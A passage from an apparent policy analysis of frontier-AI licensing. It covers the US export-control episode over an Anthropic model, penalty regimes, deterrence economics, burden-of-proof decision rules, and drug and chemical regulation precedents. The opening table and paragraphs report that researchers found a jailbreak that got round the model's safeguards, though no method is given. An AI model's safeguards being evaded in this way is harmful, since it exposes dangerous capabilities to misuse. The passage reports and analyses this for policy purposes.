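| Users could get round Fable's safeguards | Amazon | A demonstration and a report | The government, and at least partly Anthropic |
| Foreign military intelligence might get the models | Commerce Department | No details in the letter | Unknown |
| The jailbreak was minor | Anthropic | Its comparison with other models | The public saw a summary |
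| The remaining risk was acceptable | Commerce Department | Its own evaluation, after Anthropic added safeguards | Not published |
| GPT-5.6 was ready for a broad launch | OpenAI | A preview of its plans and the model's capabilities | The government |

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls. They support Anthropic's view that the danger was exaggerated, but their letter is weaker evidence than a published test would be. The administration, whose side has less public support but is plausible, told Axios that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote in a post copied in *Anthropic 13 June 2026* (2026) that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive refused. His account of this private conversation is second-hand.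 The newsletter report *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that Anthropic's new guardrails addressed the risk that Amazon's researchers had found, which suggests the model did need a fix.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The department regularly sends private letters requiring licences for particular chip exports, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but a letter this broad had no precedent. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which implies that the department lacked that power.

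Jeffrey Kessler, the department's under secretary for export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Critics can reply that the provision cited in the letter covers technologies identified through an interagency process.

A company would struggle to test these arguments in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department from Section 558(c) and from the usual rules on judicial review. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued anyway, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his statutory authority. Courts can sometimes hear such claims despite such an exemption, but the withdrawal of the controls may have left the court nothing to decide.

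Four members of Congress from both parties asked for the technical evaluations and the criteria for lifting the controls, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. With no criteria, Anthropic had to satisfy officials without knowing what would be enough. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a comment by the law firm Spencer Fane, observes that the settlement also set no criteria for reimposing the controls and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal.

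Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that the administration now decides when companies may release frontier models, without clear authority from Congress. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and judicial review.

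"De facto licensing" describes the treatment of GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI waited for an approval that no published rule required. Anthropic's case was closer to formal licensing, because the letter made access by foreigners unlawful without a licence. This moved the burden of proof from the department to the company in a single evening. If the jailbreak did expose the abilities of Mythos, there was a reason to act that fast, but much less reason to leave the evidence unpublished and unreviewed for the next 18 days.

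### The penalties for building or refusing to stop

| Law or bill | Maximum for a company | Maximum for a person |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | None specified |
| RAISE Act, New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None specified |
| EU AI Act, for developers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | None specified |
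| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | None specified |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, May draft | 10% of worldwide annual turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater | Life imprisonment |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Dissolution | 20 years in prison |

The EU's maximum fine is the same whether a developer breaches its duties, withholds documents, refuses access to its model or ignores a measure under Article 93. The Commission can therefore seek its largest fine for a refusal, which is easy to prove, without showing that the model was dangerous. Before deciding, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow a response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

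The daily penalties in the AI Kill Switch Act may be too small to deter the largest companies. A company with annual turnover of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day. If one model earned $30 million in daily profit, the company could pay the $20 million daily penalty and still gain from leaving the model on. The Secretary would need a court order, backed by penalties for contempt, to make the company turn it off.

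Under the British draft, a company that kept offending could pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each further day, or about $5.5 million in this example. A convicted company would also forfeit the weights, training data and hardware involved, and the court would normally order their destruction. If the hardware included 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each, losing them would cost the company another $3 billion.

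Sanders and Casar, who proposed the American bill's penalties, call dissolution the "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison term with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Dissolving a company would punish thousands of employees who did nothing wrong, so prosecutors might be reluctant to ask for it.

### When does a penalty deter?

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) analysed offenders as people who compare what they would gain from an offence with what they would expect to lose. On this view, a fine deters a company only if

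*q* × *F* > *G*

Here *q* is the probability that the authority both detects the violation and wins its case, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain. Suppose an illegal training run would earn a company $1 billion, and its turnover is $40 billion. A 3% fine is $1.2 billion, so *q* must be above 83% for the expected fine to exceed the gain. A 10% fine is $4 billion, so *q* must be above 25%. Both figures assume the maximum fine, but courts and regulators often impose less, which would require a higher *q*.

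The burden of proof affects *q* by changing the authority's chance of winning. Suppose the authority investigates 40% of illegal runs. If it must prove the violation, it wins half of those cases, and *q* is 20%. If the company must prove that it complied, the authority wins 90%, and *q* is 36%. Shifting the burden would therefore make the 10% fine large enough to deter. The 3% fine would still be too small, because even if the authority won every case, it would have to investigate more than 83% of illegal runs.

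Shifting the burden of proof also makes obeying the law riskier, because some innocent companies will have incomplete logs. Suppose the authority investigates lawful runs as often as unlawful ones, and 30% of the innocent companies it investigates cannot prove that they complied. A law-abiding company then faces a 12% chance of a $4 billion fine, an expected cost of $480 million. A company that breaks the law expects to pay $1.44 billion but gains $1 billion, so its net expected cost is $440 million, which is $40 million less than the cost of complying. Good record-keeping rules reduce this problem by making it easier for innocent companies to clear themselves.

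Fines tied to turnover are also weak against small companies. For a laboratory with turnover of $100 million, the maximum British fine would be £18 million, the lowest level at which the cap can be set. Even if that fine were certain, it would not outweigh a $1 billion gain. Prison is a stronger threat to the people in charge, because their employer cannot serve the sentence for them. But a severe sentence does not make up for a low chance of getting caught. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does. Most of that research concerns ordinary crime, and executives with legal departments may calculate more carefully than ordinary offenders.

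A stop order instead deters by reducing the gain. Suppose the company would earn the $1 billion evenly over a year, and the authority halts each run it investigates at the three-month mark. The company then keeps $250 million if the authority investigates and $1 billion if it does not, so it expects to gain $700 million. Under the 10% fine, it would expect to pay $800 million even if the authority had to prove the violation. The stop order would therefore make the fine a deterrent without shifting the burden of proof. But the authority would also halt the lawful runs it investigated, and the companies running them would lose much of the reward for obeying the law unless they could get the orders lifted quickly.

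## Which allocation of the burden makes the costlier mistakes

An authority can stop a harmless training run by mistake, or let a dangerous one finish because it has to wait for proof. Every allocation of the burden of proof leads to some mistakes of both kinds, so a legislature has to compare how much harm each kind does.

### A rule for comparing the mistakes

Let *q* be the chance that a run causes harm, *H* the cost of that harm and *B* the loss from stopping a safe run. *B* includes what users would have gained as well as the developer's profit. If the authority permits the run, the expected loss is *q* × *H*. If it stops the run, the expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *B*. Permission has the lower expected loss when

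*q* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose that stopping a safe run would lose $10 billion.

| Harm if the run is dangerous | Permission is worth giving if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 50% |
| $100 billion | About 9% |
| $1 trillion | About 1% |

The 50% limit corresponds to the ordinary civil standard, which suits a run whose possible harm is about as large as its benefit but works badly for catastrophic risks. Suppose a run has a 30% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. An authority that must prove that harm is more likely than not cannot stop the run, even though the expected loss is $300 billion from permitting it and only $7 billion from refusing it. Moving the burden to the developer would not help, because a developer that must prove safety to the same standard could do so by showing a 70% chance that the run is safe.

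The legislature would also have to change what the parties must prove. It could require the developer to show that the chance of harm is below 1%, or the authority to show that it is above 1%. Who bears the burden then matters only if the evidence does not support a firm estimate of *q*.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule takes *q* as given, but someone has to pay for the evidence used to estimate it. Suppose 2 of 100 planned runs would each cause $1 trillion of harm, and nobody knows which. Permitting all 100 would cause $2 trillion of harm, while refusing them all would forgo $980 billion in benefits from the 98 safe runs. Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the authority stops only the flagged runs, the expected loss falls to $498 billion. That saves almost $5 billion per run compared with refusing everything, so even a very expensive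 test would be worth doing.

In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) would give most of the investigation to whichever party can do it at the lowest cost. In their economic model, a company divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms, while the regulator can investigate only after the product is on the market. The developer can probably investigate a particular training run at the lowest cost, because it already holds the records. But a government institute might design a test for biological weapons once and use it on every company's models.

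In the model, a company may also have no reason to look for harm. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a company that discovers harm only exposes itself to a fine. If the regulator bans such products but also takes all the profit from products with known harm, the company again gains nothing by investigating. To have a reason to investigate, it must be able to keep some profit after disclosing a problem. Figueroa and colleagues mainly consider products that companies cannot easily modify, so the problem may be smaller for AI developers, which can retrain a model or add a filter. A licensing law could strengthen developers' incentive to look for flaws by letting those that report and fix them still get a licence.

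Some mistakes are also easier to reverse than others, since an authority can reconsider a refusal but nobody can recall published weights. Suppose six more months of testing would settle whether a run is dangerous, and the delay would cost $500 million. The same formula applies, with $500 million in place of *B*. If the possible harm is $1 trillion, skipping the test is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below about 0.05%. The case for a short delay is therefore much stronger than the case for a permanent refusal, as long as the test will settle the question.

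Sometimes the evidence appears only after an activity has started. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies how to combine approval beforehand with review afterwards when the activity is costly to undo. A developer could make a model's release easier to undo by first limiting it to a small group whose access it can cut off.

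Stopping one run may also fail to prevent the harm. If there is an 80% chance that another developer would cause the same harm anyway, refusal prevents only $200 billion of the expected $1 trillion, and the limit rises from about 1% to about 5%. An authority that can stop every similar run should therefore be stricter than one whose refusals send the work abroad.

Finally, experts may disagree about *q*. If one careful reviewer puts it at 0.1% and another at 5%, the ordinary average is 2.55%, above the 1% limit. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two estimates and takes the square root, is about 0.7%, below the limit. Forecasters use both methods, so the burden of proof could decide the result in a case like this.

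### Choosing a burden by its effects on conduct

Kaplow argued in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that the law should decide how much evidence to require based on how this affects people's conduct. If courts punish on weaker evidence, they deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage harmless ones, because innocent people fear being punished by mistake. The law should therefore require strong evidence where the harm is small and enforcement might discourage a lot of useful activity. It can accept weaker evidence where the harm is extreme and the acts that cause it are easy to deter and unlikely to be confused with useful work.

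This reasoning applies to penalties for past training runs. A licensing decision instead permits or prevents future work, so Kaplow compares the consequences directly. Suppose an authority slightly reduces the evidence it needs to refuse a licence. It gains by stopping more harmful projects and loses by stopping more harmless ones. It should keep reducing the requirement until the gain and the loss are equal. At that point, the odds that a borderline project is harmful are *B* to *H*, which is the same rule as above if *H* is the harm minus any benefit the harmful project would bring.

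In his example, a driving examiner should be more confident before passing someone who will transport hazardous substances than before passing an ordinary driver. An AI authority could similarly demand more evidence for a model that will control laboratory equipment than for one that edits documents.

Licensing decisions also affect what companies do before they apply, and Kaplow would count these effects. A developer that expects a refusal may never build its data centre, so wrongly refusing 10 safe projects may also prevent others from being started. But expecting a strict review gives developers a reason to train their models more carefully.

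He also shows that demanding stronger evidence can lead to more wrongful penalties, because weaker deterrence means more violations and more investigations, and investigators may accuse an innocent person each time. But he sees a good reason to require strong evidence when a government might use the legal system against its opponents. A licensing office could do this by refusing or delaying a critic's application. It is hard to write a special rule for such cases, though, without knowing in advance which cases they will be.

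### Approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models a product that is either beneficial or harmful, with evidence arriving both before and after launch. The best policy in the model sets three cut-offs for the authority's confidence that the product is beneficial. With made-up numbers, the authority might abandon the product below 20%, launch it above 95%, and withdraw it after launch if confidence fell below 70%. A product already on the market could then stay there at 80% confidence, which would be too low to launch a new one.

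A product keeps producing benefits and evidence while it is on the market. This offers some support for moving the burden of proof to the agency once a developer has its licence, as American law usually does.

Without regulation, the company in the model would launch immediately and never withdraw the product, because it would not bear the full harm. Full liability for the harm solves this if the company also receives all the benefits, but it makes the company test too few products if much of the benefit goes to other people. When the benefit to others is large enough, Henry and colleagues recommend removing liability and making both approval and withdrawal more lenient. Their example is COVID-19 vaccines, where faster approval brought large benefits to people beyond the manufacturers and their customers.

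A frontier AI system could also bring large benefits to others, but the assumptions in the economists' model fit frontier AI poorly. The model assumes that everyone sees the test results and that withdrawal ends the harm. Frontier developers keep many results private, and some publish their weights, which they cannot then withdraw. The economists also acknowledge that regulators may lack expertise or become captured. Liability is limited too, because no company could pay for $1 trillion of harm.

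Aviation shows the risk of lenient approval. Henry and colleagues report that US regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX 394 days after its first flight and had long delegated some certification work to industry. Two crashes killed 346 people before authorities around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The authorities could at least keep every aircraft on the ground while Boeing fixed the fault.

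### When American drug law moved the burden

Under the 1938 drug law, a company's application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, according to the FDA's *1962 Drug Amendments*. This was a notify-and-wait system. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official reviewing it, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which stopped the 60 days from running out. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but few in the United States.

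Congress responded in 1962 by requiring the FDA's explicit approval for new drugs. The agency also had to reject any drug that lacked "substantial evidence" that it worked (U.S. Supreme Court, 1973). Thalidomide is a good argument for explicit approval, because a less stubborn official might have let the review period expire. It is a weaker argument for requiring proof of effectiveness, since it did work as a sedative.

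Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated the cost of the change. His model predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the amendments, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page critical of the agency. The actual average from 1963 to 1970 was 16. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from missing effective drugs than they saved by avoiding ineffective ones, with a net cost equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

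Critics doubt that the law caused the whole decline. New drugs also became rarer in Britain in the 1960s, before Britain had a comparable law, and companies everywhere may have become more cautious after thalidomide. The missing drugs may also have been less valuable than average. By another count, the number of new drugs fell by 60% between 1957–61 and 1962–66, while average early sales per drug rose by about 52%. Even so, new drugs' share of all prescription drug sales fell from 20% to 8.6%, so the loss was probably real.

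Peltzman's method also relied on doctors and patients learning from experience which drugs worked, but that is hard to learn when an illness often improves without treatment. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved under the old system, it found more than 1,000 ineffective. The company in the U.S. Supreme Court case sold an extract of fruit skins for complaints ranging from bleeding to ulcerative colitis.

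A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website reports that policy experts had given an "exceedingly chilly reception" to attempts to measure whether drug approval was too strict. *Peltzman Revisited* later found that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. In a pandemic, each month of delay can lead to many deaths, so the burden of proof that is best for an ordinary medicine may be too heavy for one needed urgently.

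### Chemicals and the burden on the authority

American chemicals law put the burden of proof on the authority. When the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 took effect, about 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market without proof of safety. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection. It usually needed evidence of a possible risk, or of substantial production and exposure, even to order a company to test a chemical. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office found that the EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals under the act and required testing of fewer than 200.

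Asbestos was one of the five. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned nearly all products containing it. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos could cause cancer, but held that the agency had not properly considered less burdensome measures or justified the cost of banning each product. Congress removed the requirement to choose the least burdensome measure in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos American companies still imported.

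The European Union requires companies to prove more. Its REACH regulation, in force since 2007, requires anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year to register it with safety data. Companies had registered more than 20,000 chemicals by May 2018, the final deadline for existing ones. After registration, who bears the burden of proof depends on the decision being made.

| Decision under REACH | Who must show what |
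|---|---|
| Registration | The company must supply safety data |
| Restriction | The authority must show an unacceptable risk |
| Authorisation for the most worrying listed chemicals | The company must show adequate control, or that the benefits outweigh the risks and there is no suitable alternative |

REACH has produced far more data, but the data are not always good. The EU originally required its chemicals agency to check only 5% of registration files, and later raised this to 20% because so many fell short. Regulators therefore still need inspectors to check the data when companies bear the burden of production. It is also hard to say how much of any improvement in health is due to REACH, since many European chemicals rules changed in the same period.

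### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI authority would have far fewer cases than the EPA, so officials could examine each one closely even if they had to prove the danger themselves. But they would have much less time. Henry and colleagues put the average time from early drug testing to FDA approval at twelve years. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that any expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year.

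Most medicines harm only the people who take them, while a model could help someone attack people who have never used it, so people have less power to protect themselves by choosing a safer product. A model's possible benefits are also broader than a medicine's. If stopping a safe model would lose $100 billion in benefits instead of $10 billion, a $1 trillion harm justifies refusal only when its probability exceeds about 9%. Opponents of licensing can therefore accept the decision rule and still argue that supporters of licensing have underestimated *B*.

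### The case against licensing

An authority that judges frontier models has to learn from the companies that build them. It may hire their staff, rely on their tests and share their assumptions, and its own staff may hope to work for them later. Large developers may welcome a licensing system because it also burdens their rivals. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft both called for licensing in 2023. A $50 million safety case is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 50% for one that earns $100 million. After the United States made drug approval stricter in 1962, smaller American firms in particular left drug discovery, although the change was probably not the only reason.

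In the Stanford paper *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) warned that some proposals could protect powerful companies in this way. They also questioned whether regulating models would reduce the harm it was meant to prevent. MIT researchers had reported that students with no scientific training could get suggestions from chatbots on how to create a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found similar pointers on Wikipedia and suggested that controls on laboratories and raw materials might be more effective. They found no agency well placed to audit AI and no agreement on the standards an audit would use.

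The comparison with Wikipedia is weaker evidence now that models are much more capable than in 2023. The concern about standards has held up better, and Carpenter and Ezell share it.

Officials also have a reason to delay. The public will blame them if a model they approve causes a disaster, but few people will notice the benefits they miss when officials refuse a model. If capabilities become ten times cheaper within a year, an office that takes a year to decide may refuse one company a model that many others can by then afford to copy. Ball adds that thresholds meant for frontier models eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He considers a central government regulator a poor choice for practical and political reasons.

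### Replies to the objections

A common alternative is to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. The state would prosecute someone who used a model for fraud, for example, and would have to prove the fraud. But Ball argues that such rules can easily become onerous and even good ones are not enough. Some precautions depend on the developer, such as checking training data for security vulnerabilities and making a model resist jailbreaks. Punishing the user also comes too late if the harm is catastrophic.

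Capture can weaken a registration regime as well. A captured authority that has the burden of proof can bring no cases, which leaves little for a court or journalist to examine. A captured licensing office at least has to issue a licence, and the law can make it publish its reasons. This only partly answers the concern about capture, because a valuable licence also gives companies more reason to influence the office.

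Exempting smaller developers would reduce the advantage of large ones, as long as the authority updates the threshold when the frontier moves. The cost of a licence would also be less of a barrier to a company that can afford a frontier run, since a $50 million safety case adds only 5% to the cost of a $1 billion run. The same expense could still keep out a company that has found a much cheaper way to train, which may be the most valuable new competitor.

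Money can reduce delays and shortages of expertise. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approval times fell substantially over the following decade. Critics say the fees make the agency dependent on the companies it regulates. An AI law could charge every large developer an annual levy, whether or not it applied for a licence, so that the licensing office would not need to attract applications to fund its work.

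A deadline would also help, but the 1938 drug law shows the danger of treating a regulator's silence as approval. If officials missed the deadline, the application could instead go to an independent panel with 30 days to decide. The developer would get an answer, and an unsafe model would not become lawful because the regulator was understaffed.

Ball proposes a voluntary system to avoid relying on one regulator. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that met a higher standard of care, and certification would protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Developers could choose between competing bodies, with safeguards to stop those bodies from lowering their standards to attract business. A developer would have to persuade a certifier to get the protection, but could continue its work without it. The weakness is that a reckless company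 could stay out of the system, especially if it expected a catastrophe to bankrupt it with or without protection.

### Moving the burden as the risk rises

REACH already allocates the burden differently for different decisions, and an AI law could do the same. The table gives one possible version.

| Evidence about the model | What the developer must do | Who must persuade on safety |
|---|---|---|
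| Required tests find no warning signs | Register and report the results | The authority, to stop the work |
| A test finds a possible dangerous ability | Pause for a fixed period and answer the result | The authority, to extend the pause |
| Further tests confirm the ability | Obtain a licence to continue or release the model | The developer |
| The developer wants to publish the weights of such a model | Show that the risk is acceptable without removable safeguards | The developer, under a stricter risk limit |

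This would spare most developers a full application and let useful work continue where the evidence of danger is weak. It would also make the authority's job easier, because officials would need to prove that a model had a dangerous ability but not that someone would use it to cause a disaster.

The design has drawbacks. Each boundary adds a fact that the parties can dispute, and the tests would have to be compulsory, because a developer could otherwise stay in a lenient category by not running them. The law would also have to specify what happens to a run that loses its permission halfway through, including whether the developer may keep the saved copies.

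In the earlier example of 100 runs, the average chance of harm before testing is 2%, twice the 1% limit. A clean test reduces it to about 0.45%, so the run can go ahead, while a flag raises it to about 14%, so the developer has to produce better evidence. If the authority waited for a warning sign instead of requiring the test, it might permit all 100 runs, at an expected loss of $2 trillion.
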